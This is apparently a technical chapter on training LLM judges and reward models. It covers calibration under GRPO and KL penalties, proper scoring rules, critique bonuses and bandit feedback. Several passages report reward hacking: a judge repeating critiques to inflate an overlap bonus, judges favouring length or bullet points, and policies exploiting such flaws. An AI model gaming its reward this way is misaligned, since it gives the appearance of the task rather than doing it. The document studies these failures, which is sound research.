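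The table shows how strongly one label pushes on the log-odds of the recorded verdict. The push is $1-p$ for log-likelihood and $p(1-p)$ for expected accuracy. GRPO divides the expected-accuracy push by the standard deviation of the rewards, which averages $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over many samples, leaving a push of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Probability of the recorded verdict | Log-likelihood | Expected accuracy | GRPO |
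|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Training on log-likelihood produces the largest updates on confident mistakes, while training on expected accuracy produces almost none. Sampling makes this worse because, when the judge has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct verdict and so provide no training signal.

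The same property protects the judge from wrong labels. If a rater clicked the wrong button on an easy pair, a good judge will give the recorded verdict a low probability. Training on expected accuracy will barely change that probability, while training on log-likelihood will push the judge strongly towards the error. But when the label is right and the judge is confidently wrong, the recorded verdict also has a low probability, so expected accuracy barely corrects those mistakes either.

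On the 70–30 pair, suppose the judge has reached 95% confidence in A. Under log-likelihood, the 70 labels for A push up by 0.05 each and the 30 labels for B push down by 0.95 each. The totals are 3.5 up and 28.5 down, so confidence falls back towards 0.7. Under expected accuracy, every label pushes by 0.0475, and the totals are 3.3 up and 1.4 down. The majority's total is larger at every level of confidence, although the pushes shrink as $p$ approaches 1.

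### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty stops the judge short of full confidence, but at a level that depends on the penalty's weight $\beta$. The best policy under the penalty gives each output its starting probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the expected reward. A verdict for A earns 0.7 on average and a verdict for B earns 0.3. If the starting model is even-handed, then

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.7 - 0.3}{\beta} = \frac{0.4}{\beta}$$

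With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds are 4 and the judge is 98% confident in A. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses for GRPO on arithmetic problems, the formula gives 99.97%.

If the starting model gives A and B equal probability and a share $s$ of raters prefer A, the trained judge's log-odds for A are $(2s-1)/\beta$. No single $\beta$ makes this equal to the true log-odds for every pair. With $\beta = 0.5$, the judge's probability is close to the raters' share on contested pairs (60% when 60% prefer A, 69% when 70% do) but too low when more raters agree (83% when 90% prefer A, 88% when all do). A penalty this heavy also keeps the judge close to the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model gave A a probability of 20% and 70% of raters preferred A, the trained judge would reach only 36% and still favor B.

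### The function each algorithm climbs

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms with 0/1 rewards perform gradient ascent on some increasing function $h(p)$ of the probability of success. How an algorithm weights its samples determines the function.

The basic policy gradient climbs $p$ itself. *Rejection sampling* climbs $\log p$. It samples outputs until one is correct, then trains the model on that output as if it were a supervised example. A correct output $y$ turns up with probability $\pi(y)/p$, so the average update is

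$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p} \nabla \log \pi(y) = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla \left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right)$$

This holds in the limit of many samples, without clipping or a KL penalty.

Davis and Recht assume that each question has a fixed set of correct answers. A flexible enough model then does best by putting all its probability $p$ on that set, whichever function $h(p)$ it maximises, and they see no reason to prefer any function to $p$ itself. Preference labels break this assumption because the "correct" verdict for a pair changes with the rater. For the 70–30 pair, the model maximises $0.7h(p) + 0.3h(1-p)$, and the best value of $p$ depends on the choice of $h$.

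| Method | Function climbed | Best confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | $p$ | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 0.7 |

For GRPO, $\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$ equals $\pi/2 - \arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so the objective is a constant plus $0.8 \arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$. Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With exact averages and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the reward outweighs the penalty at every level of confidence unless $\beta$ is above about 0.6.

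Rejection sampling gives a best confidence close to 0.7 on the 70–30 pair only with enough samples. A common version draws a fixed number $M$, averages the updates over the correct ones, and skips the question if none are correct. This weights $\nabla p$ by $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$ rather than $1/p$. The best confidence is still 1 with two samples, but falls to 0.80 with four and 0.71 with eight.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a small change to GRPO. They divide each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one output in eight is correct, its advantage is 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. They also explain the link between the two objectives through the expansion

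$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and each additional sample adds a further one.

In an image-classification test where exact supervised training was possible, their method closely matched its results once it had enough samples, while the basic policy gradient made little progress from a low starting accuracy. On mathematics with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks and kept more variety in its solutions. All these tasks have fixed correct answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when raters disagree. If the method were used to train a judge, the extra weight it gives to rare successes would also go to wrong labels.

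### Proper scoring rules

A developer can instead ask the judge to write its confidence as a number and reward the number. This works if the reward is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. The log loss is one example. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. For the 70–30 pair, the average Brier score is

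$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$.

Absolute error isn't proper, because its average, $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, is lowest at $q = 1$ rather than at $q = 0.7$. This average equals 1 minus the expected 0/1 reward, with $q$ in place of $p$, so rewarding sampled verdicts for accuracy is equivalent to scoring the judge's confidence with an improper rule.

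Sampled verdicts can also produce a proper score. If the judge writes two verdicts independently and earns 1 when at least one matches the label, its expected reward is $1-(1-p)^2$ for a label of A and $1-p^2$ for a label of B. This reward equals 1 minus the Brier score, so the best confidence is again 0.7. The judge benefits from sometimes giving the minority's answer because repeating the same verdict adds no reward.

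### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to write an answer and then its confidence $q$ that the answer was correct. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

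The proof that this rewards both accuracy and calibration has two steps. For any given answer, $c$ doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model can raise its expected reward only by lowering the Brier score, and the best confidence is the answer's true chance of success $p$. With that confidence, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The expected reward rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A judge facing the 70–30 pair would have an expected reward of 0.49 for "A, 70%" and 0.09 for "B, 30%". The Brier score alone would not favor A, since both outputs have an expected penalty of 0.21.

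The log score doesn't work in general because its penalty has no upper limit. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct. Reporting that confidence honestly gives an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, but a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence gets 0. A judge choosing between two responses mostly avoids this problem because honest reports for A and B have the same expected penalty, so the correctness term decides between them. The problem returns if the judge can give an invalid verdict with 0% confidence.

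Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. They also trained a second version on mathematics.

| Training task | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 |
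| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 |

The model trained for correctness alone was badly overconfident. On the multi-paragraph questions, prompting it to analyse its own uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

A model can have low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always gave 62% confidence on the multi-paragraph questions would have almost no calibration error and an average Brier score of 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but not very well. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained afterwards with a supervised loss to predict whether answers were correct, scored 0.22. RLCR's advantage was clearer on six unfamiliar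 datasets, where its Brier score was 0.21 and the second model's was 0.27, although RLCR's calibration error there was still 0.21.

### How dividing by the standard deviation undoes the repair

A proper scoring rule fails to produce calibrated confidence if GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the reward is the log score, the label is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model's stated probabilities of A scatter closely around 0.7. Without that division, a slight increase in the stated probability raises the reward by $1/0.7 = 1.43$ per unit of probability when the label is A and lowers it by $1/0.3 = 3.33$ when the label is B. Weighted by how often each label occurs, the gain and the loss are both 1, so the stated probability stays near 0.7.

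GRPO computes the standard deviation separately for each group of outputs, and every output in a group is scored against the same label. When the label is B, the slope is steeper and the rewards are proportionally more spread out. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes both slopes the same size, and the net push upwards is proportional to $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model again moves towards full confidence in the majority's answer.

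Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in two experiments. They first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes", and rewarded a small model with the log score. With standard GRPO, the model moved to the lowest or highest probability it could state, and its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, where removing the division cut the error from 0.29 to 0.04. Accuracy barely changed in either test, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

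The distortion isn't always overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that the division preserves the right forecast only if the rewards have the same spread for every possible outcome. Otherwise it may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. *AlphaBet* leaves the division out, as do Damani and colleagues.

### A judge with a calibration term

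*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a judge from October 2026 with 26 billion parameters. The judge writes a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking score that shows which response is better and by how much. A reward for calibration lets it learn from pairs of responses from which it would otherwise learn nothing.

| Part of the output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking favours the right response | +4 |
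| Error in the ranking score | −1.2 × Huber loss |
| Error in each helpfulness score | −0.6 × Huber loss |
| Ranking contradicts the helpfulness scores | −0.5 |
| Unreadable verdict | −8 |

The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, so a single extreme score can't dominate. The developers limit the total for readable verdicts to between −6 and 4, then adjust it to keep the overall mix of rankings close to that in the labels.

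In 78% of groups, all the sampled outputs favoured the same response, so a 0/1 reward would have had no effect. The calibration terms still give the outputs different rewards. For example, if three outputs all favour the right response, with perfect helpfulness scores and ranking scores that are off by 0, 1 and 2 points, their rewards are 4, 3.4 and 1.75. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.95, 0.35 and −1.30. The developers don't divide by the standard deviation, which would amplify tiny differences in calibration.

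"Calibration" here means matching the recorded strength of preference on a seven-point scale. The judge estimates a typical rating, not the share of raters who agree. Another language model produced the ratings for most of the training examples. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Its calibration kept improving during training after its accuracy had levelled off. These results come from training with the whole reward and don't isolate the contribution of the calibration terms.

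### Calibrating a judge after training

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate a judge after training it, then use its probabilities as the reward for a policy. Their November 2026 method starts from a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no text. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the log-odds with two fitted numbers:

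$$r = \sigma\left(a \log \frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The two numbers come from 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other language models, and they stay fixed while the policy trains. The judge has no access to the reference answers.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. They compared the calibrated reward with three others. They used a random reward to measure how much the policy would improve from training alone, and the answer key to measure what a perfect reward could achieve. The third was an ordinary judge that took its probabilities from the next token and was built from the same underlying language model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure.

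| Reward | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The calibrated reward trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. Over the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during training, the calibrated reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. It is unclear whether that difference helped the policy. The gap of 1.3 points on MATH500 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. In 57% of groups the solutions were all right or all wrong, which left the better-calibrated judge few chances to improve training.

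Calibration on one set of problems may not carry over to another. The researchers also trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, using a version of the reward that gave partial credit for correct steps. On these problems, the judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, but the difference could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard problems. In a separate test on code, a hundred labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

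All these labels record whether a solution's final answer is correct. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of 0.7 reflects the judge's uncertainty. For the preference pair that raters split 70–30, however, 0.7 would be the correct probability even with complete information about the raters as a group.

Recalibration also can't restore information that training has removed. If a 0/1 reward has pushed both a 70–30 pair and a 95–5 pair to a confidence of 1, no adjustment of the log-odds can separate them. With a KL penalty, the log-odds still differ, at 0.4/$\beta$ and 0.9/$\beta$. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the judge would give the minority's verdict about once in 3,000 outputs on the first pair and once in 66 million on the second, far too rarely to measure by sampling.

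### When calibration matters

Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses only their order. Standard GRPO needs them less than other methods. With two responses per prompt, it discards the size of the gap between their scores, so a close preference has the same effect as a unanimous one.

Comparisons between prompts need calibration. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the preference pairs on which at least 90% of raters would agree. The developer needs a calibrated judge to find them, because a judge that is 99% confident about everything would keep the whole dataset. Developers also cannot compare single scores between prompts if the scores come from a model trained with the pairwise loss. When Agnihotri and Kapoor converted one such model's scores directly into probabilities of correctness, the model predicted 90% for a group of answers, but only 47% of them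 were correct.

Calibration also matters when developers average rewards. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A for its style and 90% prefer answer B for its accuracy. If one calibrated judge scores style, another scores accuracy, and the developer averages their scores, A gets $(0.55 + 0.10)/2 = 0.325$ and B gets 0.675. If both judges instead gave the majority's verdict with full confidence, each answer would get 0.5, so the policy would learn nothing from the comparison.

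## Correct verdicts with faulty reasons

Under the 0/1 reward, a flawed critique earns full credit if its verdict is right. With only two possible verdicts, that happens often.

### Guessing between two options

A judge that cannot tell which of two responses is better will still pick the one recorded as preferred half the time, and the update then reinforces its whole reasoning trace.

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 40 of 100 pairs and reaches the recorded verdict on all of them. It guesses on the other 60 and gets half right. Then 30 of its $40 + 30 = 70$ correct verdicts, or 43%, are lucky guesses.

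In mathematics, a wrong method rarely gives the right number. If each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a solver that correctly works out 40 of 100 problems and guesses on the other 60 can expect 0.06 lucky answers, or about one in every 670 correct ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare on a standard mathematics test. They also note that developers often delete multiple-choice questions from mathematics training data, or rewrite them as open questions, to prevent guessing. Neither fix works for a pairwise judge, because its task is to choose between two responses. Asking it for scores out of ten doesn't help either if the reward depends only on which score is higher.

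Lucky guesses make the training signal against random guessing weaker and noisier, but they don't reverse it. Suppose that, of ten traces for one pair, four contain sound reasoning and six are guesses, three of them correct. GRPO gives each of the seven correct traces an advantage of 0.65 and each of the three wrong ones −1.53. The advantages total +2.6 for the sound traces and −2.6 for the guesses, so guessing becomes less likely overall. If all six guesses had failed, as they usually would in mathematics, the totals would be +4.9 and −4.9.

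Shortcuts that beat chance are more dangerous. If the longer response is better in 80% of pairs and the judge's careful checking is right in only 75%, the judge earns more reward on average by always choosing the longer response.

### How often the reasons are faulty

Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators explained their choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, then measured their overlap with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra arguments. This method agreed with the team's own labels on 92% of 49 hand-labelled critiques, compared with 73% when they asked Gemini directly whether a critique was correct.

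By this measure, 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge came with flawed critiques. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution because it had more structure, and called both factually correct. The human critic had preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

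Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split each human explanation into separate points and measured the share that a judge's reasons covered. After training with the 0/1 reward, that share fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing, which was outside the training data. The proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

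*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a 14-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, that share changed by about two percentage points or less on each of three test sets, so the decline isn't inevitable.

These measures use a single reference explanation for each pair, although several good reasons may support the same verdict. Lai and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations, or to combine several annotators' reviews into one, and then to grade the judges against them. Gemini 3 Pro got the best score as a judge, with unsound reasons for only 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues argue that valid alternative reasons are rarely a problem in practice, because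 other strong models also had low rates of unsound reasons.

### Rewarding the critique

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for critiques that match the human one:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is unreadable} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda m & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the overlap with the human critique is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\lambda = 1$ and only the sound traces have $m = 1$, the advantages in the ten-trace example become 1.08 for a sound trace, −0.12 for a lucky guess and −1.32 for an unlucky one. Training now slightly discourages lucky guesses instead of reinforcing them.

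Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the team used a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. They trained this scalar model with a squared-error loss on the pairs with human critiques. They updated it at every training step, because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, and the plain 0/1 reward on the others, worked worse than giving no bonus.

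The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on each of seven benchmarks, and the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) When the judge chose among eight candidate programs in a coding test, its choices solved 86% of the problems, compared with 75% for the judge trained without the bonus and 77% for the programs without any selection.

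The bonus created new ways to earn reward without judging well. The team first based it on recall, the share of human arguments that the judge covered, and the judge learned to list a huge number of arguments. F1 penalises extra arguments, but in long runs with it the judge began repeating the same critique. Its outputs grew longer and the bonus rose, while its accuracy on the training labels fell. The team then instructed the model that measured the overlap to check for repetition.

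*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons, so a correct verdict gets no reward unless at least one reason matches. This raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges, from 76.8% to 82.9%. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

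*C2* (2026) takes another approach, which needs no human critiques. It has the model write its own rubrics and labels each one as helpful or misleading according to whether it moves the verdict towards the recorded preference. These labels train one model to write rubrics and another to decide which ones to trust. Because the labels are based on the recorded preferences, a rubric that encourages a shortcut can count as helpful if the shortcut leads to the preferred verdict.

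### Learning from written reasons without a reward

An explanation can also train the judge directly. In the method of Hong and colleagues, called self-distillation, the judge learns to match a copy of itself that has read the annotator's explanation. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)\right]$$

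where $z$ is the explanation, $s_t$ is everything the judge has read and written before token $t$, and $T$ is the length of its output. The judge samples its own traces, as in reinforcement learning, but every token has its own target, as in supervised learning. The recorded label doesn't appear in the loss. The judge can still learn the right verdict, because the explanation usually reveals which response the annotator preferred.

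The explanation makes the copy more certain of the next word in some places and less certain in others. For one pair, the judge's probability was split among criteria, but the copy, whose explanation included the phrase "correctly includes" about the better response, gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%. On a story-writing task, the judge gave "Originality" 83%, while the copy, whose explanation emphasized verifiable facts, spread its probability over words such as "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity".

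Hong and colleagues suspect that the judge memorises particular words when trained on the first kind of target, and learns the idea behind them when trained on the second. Their best version ignores the 70% of tokens where the explanation reduced uncertainty most. Ignoring the 70% where it reduced uncertainty least lowered average accuracy from 82.5% to 79.2%, so the choice of tokens matters whether or not their hypothesis is right.

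The table shows accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Self-distillation, all tokens (%) | Self-distillation, selected tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
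| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Without token selection, self-distillation improved accuracy on some subjects but reduced it on others. It also had more training data than reinforcement learning in this comparison, since the judge trained by reinforcement learning never saw the explanations. A fairer test would compare self-distillation with reinforcement learning that rewards the judge for matching the explanations.

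One- or two-sentence explanations from the annotators were enough. With a smaller judge, they gave an average of 79.0%, compared with 77.7% for machine-written rubrics nearly eight times as long. But the method depends on explanations that name the deciding reason, and Hong and colleagues haven't tested it on judges that write long reasoning traces.

### Whether the reasons matter if only the verdict counts

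Policy training uses only the judge's verdict, so a judge that always picked the right response would train the same policy whatever critique it wrote first. Unless developers also use the critique, for example to revise a response, faulty reasons do harm only when they lead to wrong verdicts on other responses.

When a judge reaches correct verdicts for faulty reasons, policy training can produce responses that exploit those reasons. Lai and colleagues give an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge could earn reward by adding bullet points to cold replies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known similar case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin that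 was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Experiments on policy training give this argument some support. Lai and colleagues trained judges with a reward of 1 only when the verdict was right and another model found that the reasons matched the reference. Policies trained with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of these judges averaged 59.7% and 61.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6% and 59.4% for policies trained with judges that had learned from verdicts alone. Policy quality correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs on which a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy. These figures cover only a handful of judges, and one whose policy collapsed during training may account for much of the difference between the correlations.

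RM-NLHF's bonus also seemed to help policies. A policy trained with its judge won 52% of direct comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39%. However, a later replication, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit after retraining both kinds of judge on the same 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. With one base model, RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and the verdict-only judge 65.9%. With another, they averaged 67.2% and 67.4%. Policies trained with the two judges differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks.

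Li and colleagues' own method did better, with averages of 69.2% and 70.3%. It learns from human critiques to write a checklist for each pair, then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. A critique's bonus is proportional to its F1 score, which is 0.67 for one that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong. If every sampled verdict is wrong, the judge also revises one attempt using the marked checklist, without being told the right answer.

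Removing only the bonus from this method raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26% and lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 68.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding better reasons can improve verdicts, though it comes from one base model. Checklist quality also mattered. When Li and colleagues stopped updating the checklist writer during the judge's training, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below that of the verdict-only judge.

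Even when a trace is sound, it may not have produced the verdict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning made models more accurate on reasoning tasks without reliably making their answers depend more on the reasoning they wrote. Adding a reward for this dependence fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. These results suggest that a judge could learn to write reasons that match people's while still choosing by a shortcut, although the experiments didn't involve judges.

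### The same ambiguity in scalar models

A scalar reward model trained on preference pairs has the same problem. The label records which response won but not why, so the model can lower its loss with any feature that tends to distinguish winners from losers. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a model can cut its average log loss from 0.69 to about 0.50 just by scoring longer responses higher. Wang and colleagues note that when the winning responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward those qualities even where they are irrelevant.

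A scalar reward model outputs a score without a reasoning trace, so developers can't compare its reasons with an annotator's. They have to check its scores for signs of shortcuts, using test pairs like those in RM-Bench.

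## Bandit feedback: learning only from the outputs that were shown

Suppose a website shows a customer a machine-translated product title, and the customer gives the translation two stars out of five. The rating doesn't show how the customer would have rated the other translations the system could have produced. Such feedback is called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. A comparison of two outputs is also bandit feedback, because it covers only those two.

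A judge trained on a finished preference dataset doesn't have this problem, because the label determines the reward for either verdict. The same dataset is far less complete for training a policy, because people compared only two of the many possible responses to each prompt.

### Two ways to use a log of ratings

One option is to update the policy directly. Given a log of outputs $y_h$ with ratings $r_h$, training maximises

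$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\, \bar\pi(y_h \mid x_h)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the policy's probability for the output, divided by the total for all the logged outputs in the same batch. Without that division, the policy could raise the objective by making every logged output more likely, including the bad ones. With it, highly rated outputs have to gain at the expense of poorly rated ones.

The other option, used in RLHF, is to fit a reward estimator to the ratings first. The policy then generates new outputs and the estimator scores them, as often as the developer likes.

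### A test with human raters

Researchers in machine translation studied both routes before RLHF was used for chatbots, and Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, sees no marked algorithmic difference between the two fields. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an early test with real people. Sixteen students used a five-point scale to rate 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

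The raters here agreed with each other about equally on ratings and comparisons, although the usual argument for comparisons is that people make them more consistently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each rater's tendency to mark high or low raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, a correction that isn't possible for comparisons. Raters who saw an item twice were more consistent on comparisons than on ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but there were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance.

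The researchers then tried to adapt a general translation model to TED talks. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 |
| Logged ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Estimator fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Estimator fitted to ratings | 28.1 |
| Automatic score against a reference, for every new output | 32.5 |

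The direct route gained little because 800 outputs were too few. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, since error-free simulated ratings of the same translations also gave 27.5. The estimators did better, but they also learned from 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts. The advantage of ratings over comparisons is also hard to interpret, because 800 rated translations make only 400 pairs.

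Kreutzer and colleagues' *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) describes an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users had given to translated product titles. The attempt failed, although similar methods had worked with simulated ratings in the same domain. The paper suggests that noise may have prevented learning completely.

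The estimator also did better in later experiments. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) used a simulated problem with ten possible actions and only 50 preference pairs. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the logged responses alone, fell short of the best possible reward by 0.44. Fitting a reward model and querying it on all the actions for the same prompts cut the shortfall to 0.32, and adding unlabelled prompts cut it to about 0.19. The extra queries required computation but no human labels.

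### Duelling bandits and regret

A system that can choose what to show next also determines what it can learn. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2012) formalised this for comparisons. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ options and sees which one wins. The paper's example is a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and uses clicks to find out which the user prefers.

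*Regret* measures what the learner loses by showing options other than the best one. Write $\Delta_i$ for the probability that the best option beats option $i$, minus one half. Showing options $i$ and $j$ then costs

$$\frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2}$$

and total regret is the sum over all rounds. It stops growing once the learner shows only the best option, paired with itself.

Take three responses with Bradley-Terry strengths of 9, 6 and 1. A beats B 60% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 86% of the time. So $\Delta$ is 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Here are two ways to spend 100 comparisons on finding out whether A is better than B:

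| Comparisons | Standard error of the A–B log-odds | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of A with B | 0.20 | 5 |
| 50 of A with C, 50 of B with C | 0.62 | 22.5 |

The true log-odds are 0.41. The direct comparisons will probably show that A is better, while the indirect ones are too imprecise to show which is better. The indirect ones also work only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If preferences can be cyclic, we can't infer which of A and B is better from their results against C.

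But a learner that compares only A and B never finds out that C is bad, and in another case C might have been the best. Yue and colleagues' algorithm, *Interleaved Filter*, therefore keeps one option as the current candidate and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops an option that is clearly worse than the candidate and switches to one that is clearly better. This removes bad options quickly, so most comparisons are between options that are close in quality. The number of comparisons needed to separate two options grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, so telling A from B takes about 16 times as many as telling A from C.

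The improved algorithm's expected regret after $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $(K/\Delta)\log T$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the best two options. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore only doubles the bound. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

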